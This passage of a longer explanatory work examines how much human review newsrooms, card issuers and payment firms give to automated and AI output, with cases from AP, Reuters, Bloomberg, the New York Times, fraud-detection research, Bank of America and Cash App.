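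Wordsmith assembles phrases by rules that people wrote in advance; it isn't a language model. Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom* describes how Philana Patterson, then an assistant business editor at AP, worked out with colleagues which stories could be written from the figures, such as a profit that beat analysts' expectations or a loss larger than a year earlier. They had to set exact ranges for what counted as a large gap between earnings and expectations, and those ranges determined the wording and whether the gap belonged in the headline.

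AP withdrew human review in stages. In the first weeks, people checked every story. Lou Ferrara, the managing editor in charge, told Beaujon (2014) that some went out exactly as the software delivered them and others had "bugs here and there". After a quarter of checking, AP sent most stories straight to customers. By January 2015 it was producing about 3,000 stories a quarter, many "without human intervention" (Patterson, *6 Months Later, AP's Robot Journalism Is In Full Swing*, The Huffington Post, 2015).

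It makes sense to check all of a template's output at the start and little of it later, because a template repeats its mistakes. The investigative newsroom ProPublica used a similar program to write profiles of 52,000 schools. Most of the first drafts had errors, usually a figure in the wrong part of the story. Editors marked up the drafts and developers changed the code, which corrected each mistake in every profile where it appeared.

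In 2015, AP still gave more human attention to stories about 300 companies that its business desk watched closely. Staff always added their own reporting to stories about 80 of these companies, and editors reviewed the stories about the other 220. Together, these stories made up about 9% of the 3,500 that AP was then producing each quarter. The arrangement selected stories by company and had no step for sending an editor those that looked wrong.

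In July 2015 this let through a story that an editor would probably have questioned. Netflix had split each of its shares into seven, but the data that Wordsmith received didn't reflect the split. The software wrongly reported that the share price had fallen by 71% and that earnings per share had missed expectations. Netflix's shares had roughly doubled in value since January, but after the split each new share traded at about two-sevenths of the old January price, which looked like a 71% fall.

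Patterson said it was wrong to blame automation, because "if the data's bad you get a bad story". His point is fair, but Wordsmith also had no warning for implausible results. AP could have held back any story that reported a price change of more than 50%. If that rule had caught 1% of 4,500 stories, an editor would have had 45 more to read each quarter.

Patterson said in White's *Automated earnings stories multiply* that AP's automated stories had far fewer errors than those its staff had written. This is believable, since people are bad at copying and comparing figures in a hurry. Patterson declined to give Nieman Reports the error rates, but did say that only two published errors had come from the algorithm itself. That count leaves out errors caused by bad data, as in the Netflix case, and any that nobody noticed. Corrections also don't reach every copy of an agency story, and uncorrected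 versions of the Netflix report stayed online.

But automation also expanded coverage. AP estimated that it freed about 20% of the time its business staff had spent on earnings, and AP resumed covering small companies it had dropped during the cutbacks of the 2000s. Without unedited stories, many of these companies would have had no coverage. AP kept the arrangement for years. In *Artificial Intelligence in Local News* (2022), Rinehart and Kung, both of AP, still described the earnings stories as coming from data feeds without human intervention.

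### AP's rules for generative AI

Editors learn much less about reliability from a quarter of careful checking when the copy comes from a large language model than when it comes from a template. The model can summarise a hundred documents correctly and invent a fact in the next, and there is no single line of code to fix. AP's first rules for such tools, published in 2023, were therefore strict. Barrett, in *Standards around generative AI*, told staff to treat anything the tools produced as "unvetted source material". Staff could experiment with ChatGPT but not use it to create publishable content. AP also barred them from using generative AI to add or remove anything in its photos, video or audio.

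AP let most machine-written earnings stories run without an editor, but it did not allow text from ChatGPT to be published even if an editor had read it. This was a sensible place to start because the two kinds of software fail in such different ways.

In 2024 the Associated Press relaxed the second policy for three types of text:

- **Translations into Spanish.** A member of the Spanish-language translation staff edits each one, and AP tells customers that it used AI.
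- **Summaries of AP stories.** A journalist edits them before they go to customers.
- **Headlines.** The model suggests them and an editor reviews them.

In all three cases the model works from a story that an AP journalist has already written, so the reviewer can compare the output with the original. This is much easier than checking an unsourced claim. But under the instruction to edit "as necessary", each reviewer still decides how much to check.

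News Machines, a newsletter, describes an AP assistant that also drafts new versions of developing stories. These are harder to check than translations because they have to combine old facts with new ones and drop whatever is out of date. Another AP tool searched more than 100 podcasts for statements by Kash Patel. Reporters who check the results of such a search can remove false matches, but they won't see the statements it missed.

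This kind of search is now common in prize-winning journalism. Eight winners and finalists for the 2026 Pulitzer Prizes disclosed using AI, mainly to get through large sets of documents, according to The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI use*. Journalists at The New York Times reversed the usual order of work by classifying cryptocurrency cases from the US financial regulator by hand and then having GPT-5, an OpenAI model, check the classifications. Used this way, the model can flag possible mistakes while people still make the decision.

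AP revised its standards again in July 2026. According to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), journalists may use AI for early research, translation, transcription and document summaries, and for help with grammar, spelling, search optimisation, headlines and story summaries. A journalist must review all AI output, and AI may not replace original reporting, source verification, fact-checking or editorial judgment.

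The list of uses is longer than in 2024, and the duty to review now covers research notes and transcripts that no customer will see. If "all" is read literally, AP could also no longer publish unedited earnings stories, because its 2022 report counts the software that produces them as AI. It seems more likely that AP meant only generative tools, but the choice between these readings affects thousands of stories a quarter.

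### Market alerts, summaries and chatbots

Journalists at Reuters can have a few seconds to review AI output. The agency uses Lynx Insight to analyse financial data and Fact Genie to process company press releases. According to Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026), in *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way*, Reuters can publish some financial alerts in six to eight seconds, and its journalists must first verify any AI-generated claim.

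Both statements can be true, but only if the check is narrow. At a normal reading speed of about four words a second, a person can read only 24 to 32 words in that time, even if the software takes none of it. That is enough to compare a short alert with one sentence of the release, but not to notice that a footnote on page three changes what the sentence means.

Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi argue that financial news tolerates this speed better than politics would, because traders spot wrong figures quickly. They do, but some traders will already have acted on the errors. Reuters's head of product explains in CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) that the agency also has a committee, chaired by its editor-in-chief, that reviews AI tools every month and can shut one down. Shutting down a tool prevents further errors but doesn't undo alerts already sent.

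Tools that scan social media carry less risk because their alerts go to journalists instead of customers. Rinehart and Kung report that AP uses AI for early warnings of breaking news and that some local newsrooms subscribe to services such as Dataminr. Reuters built its own system, Tracer, which grouped tweets about the same event and scored each group for newsworthiness and for the likelihood that it was true. Newsrooms do rank these alerts by score. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a journalist's time, and if the tool misses an event, the newsroom is no worse off than it would be without the tool.

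The New York Times reported in 2019 that roughly a third of the content from Bloomberg, which also sells news to traders, involved some automation. A program called Cyborg, for example, turned a company's results into headlines and a story as soon as they appeared. Laura Zelenko, Bloomberg's head of editorial standards, told CJR in 2026 that nothing gets published "without human oversight". That would be true whether an editor reads each automated market headline before traders do or only approved the template months earlier.

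Bloomberg's AI summaries show that AI can introduce errors when summarizing a correct article. In January 2025 the company began placing short bullet-point summaries above its articles. By the end of March it had corrected at least three dozen summaries, according to The New York Times. One gave the wrong timing for a round of tariffs, although the article below it was right. Bloomberg said that 99% of the summaries met its standards and that journalists could remove a summary before or after publication.

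A power to remove summaries is weaker than a duty to approve them, since a summary can appear without anyone having looked at it. If 1% of summaries fell short, as the 99% figure implies, 36 corrections would account for the failures among 3,600 summaries. Bloomberg publishes thousands of items a day, so unless few of them carried a summary, some substandard summaries probably stayed up uncorrected, though not all of them necessarily contained a factual error.

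The BBC uses AI tools to write bullet-point summaries and rework local stories into its own style, and a journalist must review each result before publication. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi call the time these checks take a "verification tax". Reworking a story can take a person about 30 minutes, so a ten-minute check would save about 20 minutes and a 30-minute check would save none. This creates a constant temptation to check faster.

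Editors can't review a chatbot's answers before readers see them, because the answers have to appear while the reader waits. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), which the American journalism institute offers for newsrooms to adapt, makes an explicit exception for chatbots. They can publish without prior human review if they have safeguards, draw on verified material and are regularly monitored.

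Martin Schori, formerly in charge of AI at the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, told CJR that its chatbot had answered seven or eight million questions without prompting a single email about it. Schori took this to mean that the chatbot works. It may well, but a reader who gets a plausible wrong answer has no reason to write in. Journalists would learn far more about its accuracy by checking a random sample of a few hundred answers.

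| Output | Who reads it before publication |
|---|---|
| AP earnings stories, from late 2014 | Nobody, for most companies |
| AP translations, summaries and headlines, from 2024 | A translator, journalist or editor |
| Reuters financial alerts | A journalist, sometimes for only a few seconds |
| Bloomberg article summaries, 2025 | Possibly nobody, though a journalist can block one |
| BBC summaries and restyled local stories | A journalist |
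| Aftonbladet chatbot answers | Nobody |

### Quotations that nobody said

A person named as responsible may still fail to check the right thing. On 15 April 2026 The New York Times published an article by its Canada bureau chief about the alliances Prime Minister Mark Carney had built across party lines. The article quoted Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, as saying words he hadn't said. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. The paper corrected the article in early May and, Futurism reports, added that the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the AI tool returned".

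No one had looked up the original speech, interview or transcript to confirm that it contained the quoted words. Quotations are among the easiest claims in journalism to test, because they either match the source or don't, and a text search is enough to check a written transcript.

An editor who reads only the finished article can't make that comparison. Invented quotations tend to be fluent and consistent with the speaker's known views, so an editor has little reason to suspect them. In its correction, the paper fairly blames the reporter, but it could also require reporters to attach a link or recording to every quotation that passed through an AI tool. An editor could then check the source and treat a missing link or recording as a warning.

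Ars Technica, a technology news site, had a similar failure a few weeks earlier. It fired a reporter who had inadvertently included fabricated quotes in an article while using AI, according to TheWrap. Here too, nobody checked the quotes against what the source had said, or the fabrications would have come out. Firing the reporter assigns responsibility after the fact but doesn't add a check to the next article.

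In a Wisconsin State Journal story about a local development, an AI tool invented a business, its owner and a quotation from that owner. The paper fired the reporter. Trying to phone the business would have exposed all three. Matthew DeFour of Wisconsin Watch, a nonprofit newsroom, told CJR that his organisation would have caught that kind of error. He may be right, but editors at the other papers would presumably have said the same beforehand.

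Axios has a tool that suggests clearer sentences and better grammar, and its standards team keeps testing whether the tool can also check facts. Eileen O'Reilly, who leads the team, said that the tool misses some errors and flags some correct statements as wrong. Matching quotations against a transcript is much simpler than judging facts in general, and a newsroom could automate it without a language model.

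Some rules depend on who the writer is. After its correction, The New York Times reminded freelancers that they may not use generative AI to draft, edit or rephrase their work. The paper had reason to worry about freelancers. In March, a contributor to its "Modern Love" column was accused of using AI and later said that chatbots had helped with the idea and the editing. In April, the paper cut ties with another freelancer who admitted using AI for a book review that turned out to contain plagiarism. But the invented quotation came from a bureau chief, and staff have separate guidelines and approved tools, as Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026) notes. The reminder therefore did not address how that error got into the paper.

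### The dispute over drafting at AP

The Cleveland Plain Dealer goes further and lets software write whole stories from a reporter's notes. In February 2026 its editor wrote that an applicant for a reporting fellowship had withdrawn after learning that the job meant filing notes to an AI writing tool. The news set off an argument in AP's internal chat, and *It's bots vs. reporters at the AP* (Tani, 2026) made that argument public in March.

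Aimee Rinehart, AP's senior product manager for AI and co-author of its 2022 report, defended the practice, writing that local newsrooms are so short of money that others will follow the Plain Dealer and that "resistance is futile". In Rinehart's view, reporting and writing are different skills, few people have both, and many editors would prefer an article written by AI to one written by a human. Reporters could attend an event, collect quotes and have a model write the story, which would save them time on pieces they don't care much about.

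Some AP journalists were angry, and one called the disdain for human writing "insulting and abhorrent" and argued that clear writing is as essential to journalism as strong reporting. Another felt that the people promoting these tools live in a different reality from those who report every day. AP said the discussion didn't reflect its overall position and pointed to its use of AI for translation, summaries, transcription and tagging. TheWrap adds that Rinehart doesn't work in the newsroom.

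Rinehart's economic argument is strong where the alternative is no coverage, as it was for AP's small companies, but it is weaker as a forecast of quality. A reporter who attended a meeting can check a draft about it better than any editor. But reporters also discover while writing that two notes conflict or that they never asked an obvious question. A model may cover such a gap with a smooth sentence, making it harder for the reporter to notice.

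The objection that AI prose is "slop" seems less important, since an editor can spot and fix bad prose. Tani took a middle position, arguing that AI is most useful to journalists for things they can't do themselves, such as monitoring hundreds of podcasts, and least useful for saving "a few proud writers" some minutes on their copy. AP's July standards appear closer to that view than to Rinehart's. The uses MediaPost lists include headlines and story summaries but not drafting a story from notes.

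### Reader comments

A newsroom that accepts reader comments has to moderate them, much as a small platform does. The New York Times has long had moderators read comments before they are published. In 2016 it had 14 moderators for about 11,000 comments a day, and it had the capacity to open only about 10% of its articles to comment. Even if all 14 worked every day, each would have had to judge nearly 800 comments a day, or one every 32 seconds of a seven-hour shift.

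In June 2017 the paper introduced Moderator, a tool it had developed with Jigsaw, a Google unit. Jigsaw also runs Perspective, a free service that scores comments for toxicity. Perspective defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it is likely to make people leave a discussion. A score of 0.8 means about eight in ten readers would be expected to call the comment toxic, but it doesn't measure how bad the comment is.

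Bassey Etim, then the paper's community editor, explained the comment moderation system in *The Times Sharply Increases Articles Open for Comments, Using Google's Technology* (2017). Each comment got a summary score based on how likely it was to be obscene, to be toxic and to be rejected by a Times moderator. The third estimate drew on more than 16 million comments the paper had moderated since 2007. The Times needed this estimate because it also rejects polite but off-topic comments.

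Moderator arranged comments by score, so staff could look through a group with similar scores and approve or reject the whole group at once. The Times also planned to let software approve comments that were overwhelmingly likely to pass. With the new system, it raised the share of articles open to comment from 10% to 25%, and it aimed for 80% by the end of the year. If comments had grown in proportion, staff at 80% would have had 88,000 comments a day and four seconds for each. The estimate of 88,000 is probably too high, since the articles already open were likely the ones people most wanted to discuss, but staff clearly could no longer read every comment individually.

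Batch approval falls between human review and automatic action, because a person makes the decision but may leave many of the comments unread. Suppose a moderator reads 50 comments chosen at random from a batch of 1,000, finds nothing wrong and approves the whole batch. The share of bad comments could still be as high as about 6%, or 60 comments. To be reasonably sure that it is below 1%, the moderator would have to read about 300 without finding a bad one. This risk is tolerable because readers can report bad comments once they are online. Batch rejection lacks this check, because readers don't see the good comments that a moderator rejects by mistake.

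That asymmetry matters because toxicity scores are biased in known ways. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), by Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, reports that the word "gay" appeared in about 3% of toxic comments in their training data but only 0.5% of comments overall. A model could therefore learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse and give high scores to harmless statements of identity. The researchers reduced the bias by adding harmless text that contained such words.

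Dialect causes similar errors. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive. Part of the bias came from the people who had labelled the data. Labellers who were told which dialect a tweet was probably in were less likely to call it offensive. Perspective also misses abuse that a person would easily see. Hosseini and colleagues showed in 2017 that misspelling an insult, or putting a full stop in the middle of it, could sharply lower Perspective's score.

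The harm from this bias depends on how a newsroom uses the score. If moderators read every comment and the score only sets the order, a harmless comment about being gay waits longer. If moderators reject high-scoring comments in batches, they reject that comment and others like it, possibly without reading them. A newsroom could approve comments in batches but require a person to read each one before rejecting it, which would keep most of the time savings as long as most comments are acceptable.

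Newsrooms that still rely on Perspective will need a replacement, because Jigsaw has announced that it will end the service after 2026. They can't carry their thresholds over to a new model. A score of 0.8 from a different system may correspond to a different share of readers who would find a comment toxic, or may not represent a share of readers at all. Moderators will have to label a new sample of comments and use it to reset the thresholds.

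## Fraud scores, cardholders and investigators at card issuers

A card issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card, has to approve or decline a payment while the customer waits, whereas a newsroom can hold a comment until someone has read it. Software therefore makes nearly all payment decisions alone. The first person to check one is often the cardholder, when the issuer sends a message to ask whether the payment is genuine. Investigators later review a tiny share of payments. Cardholders notice some frauds only weeks afterwards, when they read their statements and dispute a charge.

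### One payment from the till to the dispute

When someone buys headphones online, the shop's payment request reaches the card issuer through a network such as Visa or Mastercard, which can score it for fraud on the way. As of March 2026, Visa's *Risk Essentials* says the company's software evaluates more than 500 attributes of a payment in about a millisecond and uses up to two years of account history. In 2025 material for issuers, Mastercard claims to make decisions in under 125 milliseconds and handle more than 143 billion transactions a year, or about 4,500 a second.

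The issuer combines the network's score with its own rules and what it knows about the customer, then decides whether to approve the payment, decline it or ask the cardholder to confirm it.

The companies' claims about speed are easy to believe, because shops and banks would notice delays, but their claims about accuracy are harder to assess. Visa says it prevents $28 billion of fraud a year, more than twice the $12.5 billion that *FAA Framework* (2025) gives for worldwide card fraud losses in 2024. But a declined payment never goes through, so unless the cardholder answers a message, nobody knows for certain whether it was fraudulent.

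In 2024 Mastercard said that new AI techniques had raised fraud detection rates in initial modelling by 20% on average and by as much as 300% in some cases. A detection rate can't exceed 100%, so a 300% increase is possible only where the earlier system caught at most a quarter of the fraud. Visa reports in a case study that a Latin American issuer cut its false positive ratio by 90% by number of payments and 70% by value within eight months. If the issuer caught the same fraud as before, the payments it wrongly flagged were now about three times as large on average as before. That would fit Elkan's rule, under which a bank should be more willing to stop a large payment.

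Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modelled on one that their industrial partner uses every day. It has five layers:

1. The terminal checks the PIN, the card's status, the balance and the spending limit.
2. Blocking rules, which investigators write, refuse payments that are clearly suspicious. A rule might refuse any online payment to an unsecured website.
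3. Scoring rules, also written by investigators, compare each authorised payment with the cardholder's habits. A payment made within an hour of one on another continent might score 0.95.
4. A trained model estimates the probability of fraud from many such comparisons at once.
5. Investigators look at the most suspicious payments and phone the cardholders.

In this system, the trained model ranks only payments the bank has already authorised, whereas Visa and Mastercard also sell scores that reach the issuer before it decides whether to authorise a payment. When investigators find a fraud, they block the card at once and usually check its other recent payments. Even at the fifth layer, the investigator relies on the cardholder to say whether the payment was genuine.

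Cardholders are good at identifying payments made by a thief using their card, but poor at recognizing fraud when a criminal has talked them into paying. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on instant payments, assumes that a human analyst will refuse a fraudulent payment under review 85% of the time if a criminal has taken over the account, but only 55% of the time if the customer was deceived into sending it. These figures are assumptions, but the reason for the gap is sound. An account takeover leaves traces such as an unfamiliar device, while a deceived customer uses their own phone and may confirm the payment when asked.

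Card issuers are often slow to discover fraud. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) describes a real system that blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, and took a week to ten days to block a large majority. More than 90% of the accounts had at least one further payment within a day, so software that reassessed the first payment using the ones that followed could often act sooner.

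### What 500 checks can find

Suppose an issuer handles a million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its investigators can check 500 alerts a day. At 40% precision, they confirm 200 frauds and make 300 calls about genuine payments. This is far better than checking 500 payments at random, which would find one fraud every two days on average. But the investigators still find only a fifth of the fraud, and even with a perfect ranking they could find only half.

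The other 800 frauds depend on automatic declines, cardholders and disputes. The table divides them up in one possible way.

| What happens to the fraud | Number | When the issuer learns the truth |
|---|---|---|
| An investigator confirms it | 200 | Soon after the alert |
| Software declines the payment | 300 | Perhaps never |
| The cardholder rejects it when asked | 100 | Within minutes or hours |
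| The cardholder disputes it later | 350 | Days or weeks later |
| Nobody notices it | 50 | Never |

Hiring more investigators helps less than you would expect from the 40%, because they would work on lower-ranked alerts. If 20% of the next 500 alerts were fraudulent, doubling the team would add 100 confirmed frauds. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should judge a fraud model by how many frauds it places among the alerts that investigators have time to check. A measure of the whole ranking can improve because of changes among payments that no investigator will see.

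It is hard to say how many people this work takes. *PixSim* assumes a median of six minutes per case and notes that the figure has no public source. Some cases take much longer, so the average under its assumptions is just over seven minutes. At that rate, 500 alerts would take about 60 hours, or one seven-hour day for eight or nine people.

### Learning from the payments it flagged

Card issuers also use investigators' answers to train the model. In Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' formal version of the fraud-detection problem, the software ranks each day's payments and sends the k riskiest to investigators, who label all recent payments on the cards they check. Every other payment gets its label after a fixed delay, such as a month, and the system treats it as genuine if nobody has disputed it by then.

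With k at 500 and a delay of 30 days, investigators would check 15,000 alerts while 30 million payments went through. The prompt labels would cover those alerts and other payments on the same cards, and nearly everything else would have no label yet. A model trained on the prompt labels would therefore learn mainly about payments that it already gave high scores. If criminals find a method that looks like ordinary shopping, the payments get low scores, investigators don't check them, and the model isn't corrected until disputes arrive. The 50 frauds that nobody notices make the training data worse, because they are included as examples of genuine payments.

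Dal Pozzolo and colleagues train one model on investigators' answers and another on the delayed labels, then combine their predictions. Training a single model on all the labels would not help much, because the few recent ones would have little influence among millions of older ones. The researchers tested the combined method on more than 75 million online card payments made over three years and found it particularly effective. It makes better use of the recent labels but can't supply labels for payments that nobody checked.

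An issuer could also choose some payments to check because the results would help train the model, as *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) explores. Choosing these payments at random would mean catching less fraud. If investigators replaced their 25 lowest-ranked alerts each day with 25 random payments, and 20% of the alerts they replaced were fraud, they would lose five confirmed frauds a day and find one among the random payments about every 40 days. Checking payments that the model can't classify confidently would probably improve it more, though the results wouldn't measure the overall rate of missed fraud.

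Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, uses random checks for a different purpose: to decide whether software should be allowed to act alone at all. Under this framework, software may approve or block a group of payments without review only if

highest plausible error rate in the audit sample + (allowed change per day × average age of the labels) ≤ error limit

The second term accounts for possible changes in fraud since people checked the sample. Deng proves that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Two situations can produce the same past labels even though every payment the software approves today is genuine in one and fraudulent in the other.

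In a simplified version of this requirement, an issuer that wanted to be 95% sure that fewer than 0.2% of its approved payments were fraudulent would have to check about 1,500 of them at random and find no fraud, which would take the whole team in the example three days. If the labels were 30 days old on average and the issuer allowed for the fraud rate rising by 0.002 percentage points a day, it would have to check about 2,100.

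Deng tested the framework with simulated audits on three public datasets, two of card payments and one of cryptocurrency transactions. If fraud didn't change over time, software could decide 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% of cases alone, and people had to review 24.1%, 46.0% and 43.1%. Each pair adds up to more than 100% because people also audited some of the automated decisions. The totals imply audit rates of about 10%, 20% and 30%. An issuer whose investigators can check 0.05% of payments could not review nearly that many cases. The framework is more realistic for a narrow group of payments, or for a business that already reviews a large share of its orders.

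### Which analyst gets which case

Most systems treat investigators as interchangeable, but one may be good at recognising stolen cards and another at spotting false identities. Suppose there are 50 stolen-card alerts and 50 false-identity alerts, and two investigators who can each check 50. Ana is right on 95% of the stolen-card alerts and 90% of the identity alerts. Ben is right on 90% of the stolen-card alerts and 60% of the identity alerts.

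| Assignment | Share of decisions that are right |
|---|---|
| Ana checks stolen cards, Ben checks identities | 77.5% |
| Random | 83.75% |
| Ana checks identities, Ben checks stolen cards | 90% |

Ana is better at both kinds of case, so giving each case to the best analyst would send her all 100. Giving her the kind she is best at produces the worst result of the three, because it leaves Ben with the cases he finds hardest.

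*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that solves this problem for whole batches of alerts. One model estimates the probability of fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a given case correctly. An optimiser then assigns the cases to minimise the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's capacity. Training the second model requires only one analyst's decision on each past case. Many earlier methods required every analyst to judge every training case, which would be too expensive for a bank.

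The researchers tested the system on synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of which were fraudulent. In their main scenario, they weighted a missed fraud about 17.5 times as heavily as the rejection of a genuine applicant. Across scenarios with different weights and numbers of alerts, the system reduced the weighted total of errors by an average of 8.4%.

That is a useful gain for a team that can't grow, but the nine analysts were synthetic too. A formula set how often each one erred on each kind of case, and a model can learn a stable formula more easily than the habits of people who get tired or improve with practice. The system also needs records of which past decisions were right, and a real bank never finds this out for many of the applicants it rejects. *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) introduced a dataset with 50 simulated fraud analysts because no public dataset of this kind existed for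 financial fraud. Both papers come from researchers at Feedzai, which makes fraud detection software.

### Experiments with working analysts

Two experiments at an online shop tested whether analysts decide better when they see a model's score, and whether an explanation of the score helps further. The explanations listed the six facts about a payment that affected the score most, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. Three established methods (SHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME) produced these lists.

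The shop's software automatically approved 82.1% of payments and rejected 3.2%, leaving about 15% for people to review. That is a far larger share than an issuer's investigators could check. A shop has more time because it can hold an order before sending the goods.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave three professional analysts 1,300 past payments from the review band. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts, but gave each analyst different payments and used 500 payments per condition. The last column of the table shows the revenue the shop would lose through wrong decisions, as a share of the revenue from perfect decisions.

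| What analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: time | 2022: accuracy | 2022: time | 2022: revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 11.6% |
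| With random facts | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant facts | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

The score made analysts faster in both experiments, but it lowered their accuracy in the first and raised it in the second. A likely reason is that the samples contained different shares of fraud. Jesus and colleagues made half of their sample fraudulent, while Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the actual rate of 15%. In the first experiment, analysts who saw no explanations declined only about a quarter of the payments, so they inevitably missed many of the frauds. They may still have expected the fraud rate they knew from work.

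Automation bias doesn't easily explain the fall in accuracy. If the analysts had all followed the score, they should have agreed with each other more, but their agreement dropped to roughly chance level. This evidence is weak, however, because it comes from about 25 payments that all three analysts judged.

Accuracy is a poor measure in the second experiment, as it was for YouTube's software. Approving every payment would have been correct 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. The revenue measure corrects for this by penalizing a missed fraud much more heavily than a wrongful rejection. Under the study's cost assumptions, and if fraudulent and genuine payments were of similar size, approving everything would lose about 13% of possible revenue. The analysts reduced that loss to around 9% or 10%, but showing them the fraud score made no significant difference.

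Analysts could refer a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, and Amarasinghe and colleagues added 600 seconds for each referral. The score reduced referrals from 5.9% to 2.2% of payments. If the times in the table include the added seconds, as the paper suggests, then fewer referrals explain about 22 of the 28 seconds saved, and analysts read each case only slightly faster.

Explanations slowed analysts down in the second experiment without improving their decisions. Analysts were more confident with explanations, feeling sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions with real ones, compared with 24% with the score alone. They could tell good explanations from irrelevant facts, such as the last two digits of an internet address. The irrelevant facts led to much lower confidence but similar performance.

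The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of explanations, helpful or harmful, because each condition contained only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49% of the frauds with the score alone and 38% to 41% with real explanations, a difference of about seven or eight frauds. They also saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice could have affected the comparison. Analysts were slowest with SHAP, the first explanation they saw, and the researchers suggest that they later learned to ignore explanations.

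Software could also help analysts by selecting the most relevant details of each alert. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested this in an experiment on computer security alerts. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5%, and the average time fell from 187 seconds to 142. Accuracy did not improve when participants saw all the details before the selection, perhaps because they kept going back over what they had already seen. The reported statistics imply only about 13 participants per condition, and security alerts differ from card payments, but the result fits a complaint from the fraud analysts, who wanted help finding the relevant information on a crowded screen.

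*FAA Framework* proposes that an LLM investigate card fraud alerts, since most of an investigation is gathering evidence. A team of the same size could then get through more alerts. When the evidence is inconclusive, though, someone still has to ask the cardholder.

### Bank of America's fraud filter

Disputes are the last chance to catch fraud that everyone else missed. Bank of America issued prepaid cards that carried unemployment benefits for 12 US states, and claims of unauthorised payments surged in the summer of 2020. The *Consent Order* (2022) from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) describes how the bank then automated the decision on many disputes.

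Until September 2020 an investigation could include comparing where a payment was made with where the customer lived, looking at cash machine footage and contacting the customer. From 28 September the bank ran each claim through a "Fraud Filter" with three indicators. If a claim matched any of them, the bank automatically decided that no error had occurred and, for most of the following months, froze the account. Customers with frozen accounts couldn't use the money already on the card or receive new benefits on it.

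The filter treated people who reported fraud as probable fraudsters. Some probably were, since benefit fraud was a problem during the pandemic. But the CFPB found that the bank had rejected about 188,000 claims from wrongly treated customers without further investigation. The order doesn't include the number of claims the filter rejected correctly, so the filter's precision is unknown.

The bank knew that the filter couldn't establish fraud by itself. It acknowledged in an internal presentation in September 2020 that establishing fraud would take a detailed review of each account, which the volume made "unmanageable". The 188,000 claims averaged about 740 a day until the bank stopped relying on the filter alone in June 2021. Reviewing them for half an hour each would have occupied about 53 people every day. The actual workload would have been larger, because staff would also have had to review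 the fraudulent claims, but a bank with $2.5 trillion in assets could probably have reviewed many more cases than it did.

The bank also applied the filter to past claims and reversed refunds it had granted to more than 11,000 customers in California. Some of those refunds had followed a human investigation. In those cases, an automatic check overrode an investigation that had considered more evidence, though a new rule might reasonably prompt a review of old decisions.

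Getting a mistake corrected was hard. Californians with frozen accounts generally had to prove their identity to the state's benefits agency. In July 2020, the agency had about 1,400 staff for 6.7 million calls a week, and in August it resolved 1% of calls. The bank made exceptions for people whose complaints reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer or the media. As with the YouTube channels restored after public complaints, well-connected people had a better chance of human review.

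From March 2021 the bank blocked cards instead of freezing accounts, and customers could lift a block by proving their identity directly to the bank. Like YouTube's decision to withhold strikes in 2020, the change made a mistaken flag less harmful.

The order barred the bank from rejecting these claims or freezing these accounts solely because of an automated filter, a restriction similar to European limits on automated decisions. It also required the bank to consider all relevant information, compensate customers and pay a $100 million penalty. A second regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined the bank $125 million and required a committee to oversee the card programme, according to Reg Report's *Actions BofA must take over botching of unemployment benefits card program detailed* (2022). Bank of America settled with the CFPB without admitting or denying the findings.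 The bank told PYMNTS that the states had hired it and pointed to their responsibilities. The states decided who qualified for benefits, but US law made the bank responsible for investigating disputed payments.

### The backlog at Cash App

At Cash App, a payment app owned by the US company Block, software raised alerts about possible money laundering, not card fraud, faster than people could review them. An analyst had to decide whether to file a suspicious activity report, which tells the authorities about a possible crime. The backlog grew from about 18,000 alerts in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) *Consent Order* (2025).

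The regulator gave two causes. Block had failed to predict how Cash App's growth would affect the number of alerts and the staff it needed, and it had introduced new monitoring tools that generated more alerts. Such tools may find more crime, but if the team stays the same size, the extra alerts can also make it slower to act on what they find.

A small shortage of analysts is enough to build up a backlog like this. If the backlog grew over two years, about 200 more alerts arrived each day than analysts cleared. At 20 minutes per alert, ten more analysts working every day could have kept it from growing. Once it had reached 169,000 alerts, the same ten would have needed more than 800 working days to clear it.

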